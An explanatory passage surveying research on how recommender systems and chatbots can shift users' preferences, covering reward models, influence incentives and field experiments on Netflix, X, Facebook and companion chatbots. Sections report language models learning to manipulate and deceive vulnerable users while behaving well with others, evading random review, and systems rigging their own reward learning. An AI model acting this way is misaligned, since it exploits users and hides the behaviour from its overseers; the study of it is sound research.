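Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step, natural Bob scores the first step at −100 and influenced Bob scores each later step at 100. Over two steps the total is 0, while leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, influencing him yields 100 and leaving him alone yields 30, so influence yields more reward at any horizon longer than two steps.

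Many recommender systems have an objective close to this one. Their developers use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its policy towards those that raise its total reward. The reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and each click depends on the user's preferences at the time.

Over ten steps, the three ways of scoring Bob's case give these totals:

| Scored by | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
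|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob throughout | −1,000 | 100 |
| Influenced Bob throughout | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy scores best under every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous in this sense, but the policy that maximises real-time reward is to convert him.

A defender of real-time reward can say that, if the scores are right, Bob is better off converted. If natural Bob really hated the prospect, he should have scored the first step low enough to outweigh all the later scores, which over ten steps means below −800. But he could work out that number only from influenced Bob's scores, and influenced Bob could then raise them in response. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and note that the two could keep lowering and raising their scores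 in response to each other forever.

Real-time reward can even favour influence that a person rejects in every cognitive state. In another of their examples, a person at first scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, yet nine steps of influence followed by one of inaction give a total reward of 185, compared with 50 for ten steps of inaction.

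The gain comes entirely from treating her 25 as more than her 5. As with city and country life, we cannot compare the two using her preferences in each state. A recommender that maximises clicks makes the comparison anyway, because it can count clicks on the same scale in both states. If influenced users click more, the system gains by influencing them, whether or not the extra clicks make them better off.

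We also can't tell from the scores alone whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers to Diana's case as to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and her AI trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want to do until she has started. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, or at least hesitate. A rule based only on the scores and the transitions has to treat the two cases alike.

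Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a policy with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy makes a person's reward function develop differently than it would under inaction. This broad definition includes side effects. If an objective rewarded only random behaviour, and random behaviour happened to change people's reward functions, the objective would create an influence incentive even though changing them did not raise the reward.

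### Scoring by the person's first preferences

If the trouble comes from counting scores that the system has influenced, an obvious remedy is to ignore them. The developers could learn the person's reward function at the start and use it to score every later step:

Σ *R*_θ(0)(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*), *s*(*t*+1)).

This is initial reward, and reward modelling can be interpreted as using this objective. It protects Bob if the developers meet him in his natural state, because in that state he scores every conspiracy theory at −100.

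If the system first encounters a user after he has become a conspiracy theorist, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he came to his senses by chance, the system would ignore his new preferences and convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his reward function every month might not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will say each month that he wants to remain one.

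A system that maximizes initial reward can also lead a person away from the preferences that reward is based on. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. By his initial scores, the assistant should do so and then keep encouraging him. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores each step of it at −10. The best policy would be the same if he scored each step at −1,000, because the objective never uses the scores he gives as a poet. A policy can therefore be optimal by a person's initial preferences no matter how unhappy it makes him.

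One could reasonably defend the assistant's conduct in the first year, because Derek knew poetry would not make him happy and wanted it anyway. That defense is much harder to make after ten years in which he has asked to stop.

### Putting the person into the state

A developer can try applying Stigler and Becker's approach to Bob by adding his cognitive state, θ, to the state of the world, *s*, so that the full state is (*s*, θ). One fixed reward function then scores every combination of action, world state and cognitive state. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, so a best policy exists and the developer can search for it with the usual methods.

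The developer still has to choose the fixed function's values. When the system shows a conspiracy theory to influenced Bob, natural Bob scores the step at −100 and influenced Bob scores it at 100, but the function can assign it only one number. If the developer enters 100 and uses Bob's current scores everywhere else, the objective is real-time reward again. Using his current scores also requires a choice when a step converts Bob, because he begins the step in one cognitive state and ends it in another. The rule uses the first state, with no reason given.

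The developer could instead take a weighted average. Let *w* be the weight on natural Bob's scores. Showing conspiracy theories then earns

−100*w* + 100(1 − *w*) = 100 − 200*w*

per step, and doing nothing earns

10*w* − 100(1 − *w*) = 110*w* − 100.

With *w* at 0.6, converting Bob earns −20 and leaving him alone earns −34, so the system should convert him. With *w* at 0.7, the rewards are −40 and −23, so it should leave him alone. Both developers have a well-defined model with a fixed reward function, and the mathematics doesn't favour either weight.

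Carroll and colleagues also prove that this method works for any standard that scores a whole course of events. They include the entire history in the state, set every reward except the last to zero, and make the last reward equal to the score. A fixed reward function therefore exists both for a policy that converts Bob and for one that protects him, so the existence of such a function is not evidence for either policy.

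This helps a developer who has already chosen a standard, because it turns an unfamiliar problem into one that existing software can handle. Asking Bob to choose the weights would still require choosing a standard, because natural Bob and influenced Bob may choose different weights.

### How far ahead the system plans

Some researchers have proposed giving systems a short planning horizon, so that they cannot gain by changing what a person will want later. Others have argued that a longer horizon removes some bad incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

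A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty conversations to change someone's politics, a system trained on episodes of five conversations cannot carry out the whole plan during training, so it cannot learn that the plan increases its reward.

A longer horizon can also make influence worth its cost, as it did with Bob from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about this. Their Theorem 1 applies to models with these features:

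- There are finitely many states and actions, and nothing happens by chance.
- The person has two possible cognitive states and starts in the first.
- The system can reach a point where one particular action moves her to the second, and nothing can move her back.

Suppose that, after the change, some policy earns a higher real-time reward per step in the long run than any policy could earn without changing her. Then, by the theorem, every best policy changes her whenever the horizon is long enough.

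This is because the loss from changing her is fixed, while the benefit grows with every step. If the system loses 1,000 by changing her and then gains 1 more per step, it comes out ahead after 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers whenever the system stops, but the same arithmetic applies while it continues. The theorem doesn't require the change to be harmful. A language course that leaves a pupil able to enjoy foreign films could meet all its conditions. The theorem is also about the best policies, which training may fail to find.

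The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a system with a longer horizon can take the later drawbacks of influence into account. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait. Suppose a trusting reader scores an ordinary article at 5 and a misleading headline at 8, but the headline leaves her so disillusioned that she scores whatever she sees the next day at 1. A system that plans one day ahead shows her the headline, because 8 is more than 5. A system that plans two days ahead compares 8 + 1 with 5 + 8, so it shows the article first and plans to use the headline the next day. But the next day it plans two days ahead again and postpones the headline for another day.

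Here the short horizon creates the incentive. The system damages the reader's trust because its objective excludes what happens to her afterwards. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But they warn that a longer horizon could let a recommender find habit-forming strategies that one with a short horizon would miss.

### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

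It isn't always clear how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would watch during the whole session. It chose only the next video, but its prediction also depended on what it would recommend afterwards. If developers repeatedly deploy such a system, collect new data and retrain it, each round improves the choice of the next video, given how the system currently chooses the later ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session. Real predictions are imperfect, users change for other reasons, and services often rearrange recommendations for variety, so it is an open question how close real systems come to that policy.

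Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. They warn that changing the learning algorithm or how developers train it can reveal the incentive, with unexpected results, and the YouTube example shows how ordinary retraining might do so. They also see a benefit in keeping the incentive hidden, because this discourages every strategy that relies on manipulating people's preferences without the developer having to list the strategies.

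Their auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data that a system's own predictions or behaviour bring about. One of their settings is a content recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its accuracy without any individual changing. Suppose it has 100 users, of whom 50 read only sport and 50 read a bit of everything. It predicts the sports fans' clicks correctly 90 per cent of the time and the others' 60 per cent of the time, for an average of 75. If it bores half of the second group into leaving, its average rises to

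(50 × 90 + 25 × 60) / 75 = 80 per cent.

The system does not predict any user's clicks better than before. Applying the dynamic-reward model separately to each user who stayed would not reveal this gain.

A system that is still learning what to maximise while it acts can also gain by influencing the person's feedback, as *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong et al., 2020) points out. For example, an assistant might ask the concert-goer what she likes, and she might tend to name whatever she did last. If it can achieve a value of 10 by satisfying a wish for concerts but only 4 by satisfying a wish for dinners, it does best to ask her after a concert. Such a learning process is riggable, because the system can steer it towards the answer it can satisfy better.

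A process is unriggable if the system cannot shift the average answer it expects, but the system can still manipulate such a process. Suppose a user who is asked honestly whether she prefers concerts or dinners is equally likely to name either, and each is equally likely to turn out cheaper. The assistant arranges in advance to ask her after a concert if concerts are cheaper and after a dinner if dinners are. She names whichever she has just had, so she still names each half the time, but her answer now always matches the cheaper option.

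To rule this out, the learning process must be uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function it learns depends only on facts outside the system's control. Armstrong and colleagues' "counterfactual" method can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the system learn from the feedback a person would have given if the system had followed some fixed default policy. Developers then need a good estimate of that feedback, which is difficult to get when the person has used the system for years.

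A perfect estimate would stop a system from gaining by changing its own target, but the system may still gain by changing the person. Derek's assistant uses scores that he settled before it acted, and the best policy by those scores still makes him an unhappy poet.

### A recommender that moves its users

These arguments concern the best policy for a given objective. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders on simulated users to see whether ordinary training would find such policies.

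The researchers represented each user's preferences as a direction, measured in degrees, and every user started near 130°. Users got more from an item the better it matched their direction. In each of ten rounds, the recommender offered a selection, the user picked an item, and her preferences moved a little. This movement followed the theory of chosen preferences by Bernheim and colleagues, so users drifted towards preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. The researchers also made users choose less randomly near 80°, and much less so near 270°. A recommender could therefore get more engagement from users after moving them to either direction.

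One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another maximised engagement over the long term. The researchers gave the items that users chose three scores, based on the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations, which approximate having no recommender. A third recommender maximised the sum of all three scores over the long term. This penalised it for moving users towards items that they would not have valued initially or without its influence.

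| Items scored by | Short-sighted | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead raised engagement by 31 per cent and drove users' preferences into one small region. What users ended up consuming was worth nothing by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but not as far.

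The penalty kept users much closer to where they started, but engagement fell by 30 per cent, to below what the short-sighted recommender achieved. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would notice it. The rise in the sum is also weaker evidence of benefit to users than it looks, because the penalised recommender was the only one in the table trained to maximise that sum. The rise shows that the training worked, but whether users were better off depends on whether their initial and undisturbed preferences are good standards, and the researchers themselves call the initial preferences a very crude one.

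Developers of a real service cannot observe preferences directly. The researchers therefore trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of offers and choices, and repeated the experiment using that model in place of the users. The penalised recommender still scored far higher, but the model estimated the unpenalised one's total at 7.17, when by the users' true preferences it was 3.36. The estimates ranked the two correctly, but a developer who approved any recommender with an estimated total above 5 would have wrongly released the unpenalised one.

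### A chatbot that picks its targets

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) ran a similar test, using reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users in settings that resembled practical chatbot use. The feedback stood in for signals such as a thumbs up, which companies are increasingly interested in using alongside ratings from paid annotators. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception.

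The models also learned to identify and target users vulnerable to manipulation while behaving properly with everyone else, even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable.

Training on user approval would favour manipulating only the users who are vulnerable to it. Suppose 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, and an honest reply gets a thumbs up from 60 per cent of all users, vulnerable or not. A manipulative reply gets one from 90 per cent of vulnerable users but only 20 per cent of the rest, who recognise the manipulation. Manipulating everyone would lower the average approval rate to 21.4 per cent, while manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it from 60 to 60.6 per cent. The gain is tiny, but training rewards any improvement it can detect, and the average includes no penalty for manipulation.

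Such behaviour is also hard to find. If the developers read 50 conversations chosen at random, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them involves a vulnerable user. If they read 100, the chance is 13 per cent. When they find a manipulative reply, they may take it for a rare accident, since most other conversations look fine.

The experiment doesn't show that the models changed what users wanted. A user who gives a thumbs up because a chatbot has lied to her may want exactly what she wanted before, like the buyer of face cream. This still counts as influence in the dynamic-reward model, because cognitive states include beliefs. An economist who keeps beliefs separate from tastes would say the chatbot had learned to get good ratings for bad service. The recommender experiment comes closer to showing a change of taste, but only because the researchers programmed users' preferences to change.

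In both experiments, the researchers decided how simulated users would respond. They found that if people respond in those ways, a system can learn to exploit them through standard training. The experiments don't show whether people do respond in those ways, how many are vulnerable, or how far their preferences would move. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting is like that. They also expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world, which their simulated users did not have.

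Real users also hear from people outside the system. If a chatbot encourages someone to make a bad decision, her sister may disagree, and she may stop trusting the chatbot and cancel her subscription. If the developers' data included the cancellation, optimizing over a longer horizon might make manipulation unprofitable, as it did with clickbait. But the manipulation might last longer than any simulation predicted if her sister agreed with the chatbot, or if she had stopped calling her sister.

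## Evidence that recommender systems and chatbots change what people want

Researchers who train a system on simulated users decide in advance how those users will respond. Experiments on real people can measure the response, but most record what people watch, click or believe, all of which can change while tastes stay the same.

### What would count as evidence

A recommender offers crime drama to people who already love it, so their tastes and their recommendations will match even if the recommendations have no effect. Researchers can remove this problem by assigning recommendations at random, because the groups should then differ on average only in what they see.

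Researchers also need to measure what people want separately from what they use and believe. A woman may watch more crime drama without any change in her tastes, because it is at the top of her screen or because she has heard that a new series is good. Finally, the difference should last after the exposure ends. In the digital addiction experiment, the drop in phone use lasted after the payments stopped.

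Suppose a music service picks half its listeners at random and fills their recommendations with jazz for three months. By the end, jazz makes up 40 per cent of their listening, compared with 10 per cent for everyone else. The service then gives both groups the same recommendations, and the shares become 22 and 10 per cent. So 18 points of the original 30-point gap depended on the recommendations being shown at the time. Next, the service sends everyone a guide to the best jazz records, which raises the comparison group to 14 per cent and leaves the jazz group at 22. Information therefore accounts for another 4 points. Six months later, the gap has shrunk from 8 points to 5. Those 5 points are at most a lasting change of taste, and Stigler and Becker would attribute even them to listeners having learned to appreciate jazz better.

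Asking people what they want is quicker, but the question can influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people express different preferences when they choose, rate or price the same options. People also favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. Randomly assigning exposure helps because both groups answer the same question. It does not help if the exposure changes how people use the rating scale, for example if a month of using a witty chatbot raises their standard for calling anything "engaging".

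### When the menu changes

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested a set of improvements to Netflix's recommender with more than 8.5 million subscribers. The improved system needed less data to identify suitable titles, so it recommended more moderately popular titles that matched subscribers better, and overall engagement rose.

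This is good evidence that behaviour changed, but tastes need not have changed. Subscribers may watch more because it has become easier to find something they would already have liked. In Stigler and Becker's terms, the shadow price of an enjoyable evening has fallen.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, measured attitudes as well as viewing. They built a YouTube-like website with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, people watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. Some people got sets in which three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while the rest got sets in which two did. The four experiments had 8,883 participants, who watched for an average of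 23 minutes.

Compared with balanced recommendations, the slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. But a slanted menu would have a similar effect on people with no preference. Someone who starts with a liberal video and then picks at random has a 75 per cent chance of choosing a liberal video next. For the three choices after that, the chances are 62.5, 56.3 and 53.1 per cent. The average is about 62 per cent, which is 12 points higher than the 50 per cent under balanced recommendations.

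Slanted recommendations barely changed attitudes. In one of the three experiments, they made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. Nearly all the other effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero. The measure was sensitive enough to pick up small changes, since the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, and the choice of first video had estimated effects on moderates two or three times that size.

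In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues chose the videos and made some sequences increasingly extreme. Across all four experiments, they found no substantial effect on political attitudes. They do not rule out effects from years of viewing or on a few vulnerable people, and they studied only two political issues. They also cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news without detectably changing their attitudes.

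### Engagement and what users say they want

Engagement can also be a poor guide to what people want at a single moment. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

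Milli and colleagues found that users did not prefer the political tweets Twitter's algorithm selected, although Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the service. The algorithm also favoured tweets expressing hostility towards the other side, and users said these made them feel worse about their political opponents. Users reported that the algorithm's tweets made them happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the tweets to make users happier but to reduce the other three emotions.

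The study shows that a recommender can raise engagement without giving users more of what they say they want, so developers cannot treat a rise in engagement as evidence of a new taste. It does not show that Twitter changed anyone's wants, because the study did not change what anyone saw over time.

Milli and colleagues also worked out what timelines users would have seen if Twitter had ranked tweets by their answers. These timelines contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the user's existing views. The answers may reflect years of using Twitter, so we cannot infer from them what people would have wanted without it.

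### Turning an algorithm off and on

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election that replaced the usual algorithm with a chronological feed for some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The change had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. An interview with Guess, the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, covers two related experiments, one reducing posts from like-minded sources and the other reducing reshared posts, neither of which changed attitudes.

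If turning an algorithm off has no effect, the algorithm may never have influenced anyone, or its earlier influence may have lasted. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by also turning an algorithm on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

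The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally differ.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
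| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All but the last of the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, but turning it off had no statistically significant effects. For example, 25.2 per cent of people who switched to the algorithm called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who kept the chronological feed.

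Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. Among participants who began with the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts afterwards, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Suppose a woman follows 20 accounts, 2 of them conservative, and the algorithm shows her another 4 conservative accounts, which she follows. If all the accounts post equally often, conservative posts rise from 10 to 25 per cent of her chronological feed and stay at that level after she turns the algorithm off.

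Her list of accounts works much like consumption capital, because past use changes what she gets from using X now. But the list could influence what she reads for years even if her tastes never changed. Bowles's test would be whether she also behaves differently away from X, for instance in which magazines she buys.

The results on policy priorities come closer to showing a change in wants, because participants ranked the issues they thought the government should deal with. But someone who reads more about crime may rank it higher because she now thinks it is more common, even if she values safety no more than before.

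The evidence for persistence is also indirect. The researchers compared people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who mostly had the default, rather than turning the algorithm on and later off for the same people. The contrast remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may differ in ways they could not observe, such as how much control people like to have.

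### Removing hostile posts

A third approach keeps the algorithm but changes users' exposure to one kind of content. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days of unchanged feeds, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others for a week. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the experiment.

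The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility, but both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller.

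This result is compatible with the finding that X's own algorithm had no effect on hostility between the parties. The extension reduced users' exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent, whereas turning on X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by only 2.9 percentage points.

Piccardi and colleagues detected no change in time spent on X, reposts or likes. A company that judged the intervention by engagement alone would have missed its effect on how users felt about their political opponents.

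Warmth towards other people seems more like a taste than an opinion about a court case does. But someone who sees fewer hostile posts may feel warmer towards her opponents because she now believes they are less hostile. We also don't know how long the effect lasted. Seeing more hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but the final survey no longer detected these effects.

### Chatbots that persuade and flatter

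Most experiments on persuasive chatbots measure beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their own views on policy. They also cite Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024), who found that short conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. This is better evidence of a lasting change than the feed experiments provide, but the change was in people's beliefs about events rather than their preferences.

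Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested many language models on tens of thousands of people. They found that models were most persuasive when they packed their arguments with factual claims, and that techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. If people changed their political positions because of these claims, the models changed their beliefs about the world, as a false advertisement changes what a buyer believes about a face cream.

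A chatbot's flattery may affect people by reinforcing a position they already hold. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues asked people to discuss personal conflicts with chatbots. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

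A man who no longer wants to apologise to his brother may now care less about him, or he may care as much as before but the chatbot may have persuaded him that his brother was to blame. Researchers could test this by showing him evidence that he was at fault and seeing whether he then wanted to apologise. His wish to use the chatbot again is also ambiguous, since he may want good advice as much as before and wrongly believe that the chatbot provides it.

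### A month with a friendly chatbot

When people choose how often to talk to a chatbot, heavy use may be either a cause or a result of wanting it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) by asking 2,028 British adults to follow the same schedule, talking to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot.

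The researchers made the versions by changing the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They found a pattern of activity associated with seeking a relationship, then added or subtracted different amounts of it. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, while the coldest was formal and impersonal. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

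The researchers measured liking and wanting separately. To measure liking, they asked participants after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19. Developers who collected ratings only after first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people would like a warm chatbot a month later.

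Wanting followed a different course. Each week, the researchers asked people how sad they felt when their conversations ended. People with warmer chatbots were 6 points sadder on average, and their sadness grew faster over the month. At the end of the month, their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also 5.8 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). Both measures were highest with the moderately warm version, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were a little less warm than that.

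Participants differed widely from the average trends. Forty-five per cent came to both like and want the chatbot more, but 23 per cent came to want it more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that a warmer chatbot put one additional person into this latter group for every 23 people who used it. When the conversations were also personal, the figure was one in 11.

Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so the increase may partly reflect the approaching end of the study. The 5.8-point difference is between warmer and colder chatbots, so some of it could come from colder chatbots putting people off AI companionship. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. They wanted AI companionship less than the people who had talked every weekday, which suggests that warm chatbots raise demand,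 but the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random.

The chatbots also changed beliefs. On average, participants still thought of their chatbot as more like a tool than a friend, but people with warmer versions placed it 14 points closer to "friend" than people with colder versions did, and their belief that AI systems are really conscious was 5 points stronger. Someone who comes to believe that a chatbot has feelings may want its company more because she has always wanted the company of beings with feelings. So the experiment can distinguish a change in wanting from a change in use or liking, but not from a change in belief.

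Even if beliefs had stayed the same, Becker and Murphy could describe the results as a harmful addiction, in which liking falls and wanting rises while the utility function does not change.

Judged by their health rather than their wants, participants gained little from the month. Warmer chatbots had no discernible effect on emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing) or social health (a combined measure of loneliness and social connection). People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers think this is more likely a missed benefit than a harm, because emotional health improved in the politics group and stayed about the same in the other.

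It is unclear whether the new wants last. The main experiment measured them at the end of the month, just after the daily conversations ended. In the separate study, a single conversation with a warmer chatbot had no detectable effect on demand for AI companionship a month later.

### Real conversations and advertisements

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic researchers searched real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, but more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to rate conversations with these signs more favourably, which would matter to a developer who trained on such ratings.

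This evidence is observational, since nobody assigned people to different versions of Claude. A user who lets a chatbot write every message to her partner may have stopped trusting her own judgement because of the chatbot, or may have turned to it because she already distrusted herself. The conversations also don't show what she wanted a month later.

Much less is known about advertising in chatbots. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test labelled advertisements in ChatGPT, separate from the chatbot's answers. In *GenAI Advertising*, Brian Tang and colleagues (2024) studied a chatbot that worked product recommendations into the answers themselves. Participants struggled to notice the advertising and rated answers with unlabelled advertisements more highly. When they learned about the advertisements, they found them manipulative and intrusive.

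These results concern what people notice and how they judge the chatbot, and they give little indication of what people would buy. To find out, researchers could randomly vary which brand a chatbot mentions and then record purchases, much as economists have compared sales in markets with different amounts of television advertising. A rise in sales would still not show that tastes had changed, because a woman who asks for a good running shoe and buys the first one the chatbot names may just trust its advice. It would be stronger evidence of a change in taste if she still preferred that brand a year later, after trying several pairs without seeing their labels.

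### The lock-in hypothesis

Models learn from what people write, and people in turn learn from the models' output. Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that this feedback loop could entrench existing beliefs and values, reduce their diversity, and eventually make false beliefs very hard to dislodge.

They tested the idea with simulations and with records of people's conversations with GPT models. The diversity of ideas in the conversations fell suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. But a new version can also attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks, and either could narrow the range of ideas without changing anyone's mind. The hypothesis also requires later models to learn from the narrower conversations and narrow users' ideas further, and a fall in diversity after a release does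 not show that this happened.

Experiments on persuasion provide only limited support for the loop. In most of them, a chatbot moves people towards a position the researchers chose, whereas the hypothesis is that models strengthen views people already hold. The experiments on flattery are closer to this, because people became more certain of their own side of a conflict.

The model by Tomašev and colleagues shows what else we would need to know. An assistant pulls a user's values, *V*, towards its record of them with strength α. Meanwhile, experience pulls her values towards *E*, the values that suit her circumstances, with strength *w*. As before, λ is the speed at which the record catches up with her present values. If *E* moves by *v* at each step, and we leave out the influence of other people and random changes, their equations imply that she eventually lags behind by

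*E* − *V* = (*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ).

With *v* = 0.01, *w* = 0.1 and no influence from the assistant, she lags by 0.1. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, she lags by 0.3. Her values still change as quickly as her circumstances do, so this is a delay, not a permanent lock-in. But if the assistant never updates its record, her values change at only a third of that speed and she keeps falling further behind. The model assumes that people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, even if both are out of date, so she may not notice.

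The result depends heavily on α, which Tomašev and colleagues set by assumption. An experiment could estimate α by giving some people an assistant that remembers their earlier views and others one that does not, and comparing how quickly the two groups' views change. Kirk and colleagues varied whether their chatbot remembered past conversations and found no effect on most of the outcomes they measured, but they were not testing whether memory kept people closer to their earlier values.

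### Beliefs, behaviour and tastes

The main experiments all found that something changed, but in each case there is an explanation that leaves tastes alone.

| Experiment | What changed | Explanation without a change of taste |
|---|---|---|
| *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* | Viewing | Suitable titles became easier to find |
| Liu and colleagues | Viewing | People chose from a different menu |
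| Guess and colleagues | Time on the platforms | The feed was less engaging |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Political opinions and accounts followed | People had new information and kept their lists |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Warmth towards opponents | People thought their opponents less hostile, or more so |
| Kirk and colleagues | Demand for AI companionship | People had new beliefs about AI, or a habit |

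The persuasion experiments give the clearest evidence of changed beliefs, and the Netflix and YouTube experiments give the clearest evidence of changed behaviour. The increased demand for AI companionship is the best candidate for a change of taste, because all participants had the same schedule of conversations and the warmer chatbots were no more helpful than the colder ones. A follow-up several months later could give all participants the same information about whether AI systems have feelings, then let them choose between an hour with a chatbot and an hour with a friend. If those who had used warmer chatbots still chose the chatbot more often, new beliefs would be a less likely explanation, but Becker and Murphy could still attribute the difference to habit rather than a change of taste.

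## Proposed targets for AI systems when preferences change

For health reasons, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this case to show that even if the assistant has accurate records of what Alice wanted before and what she wants now, its developers must still decide which it should act on.

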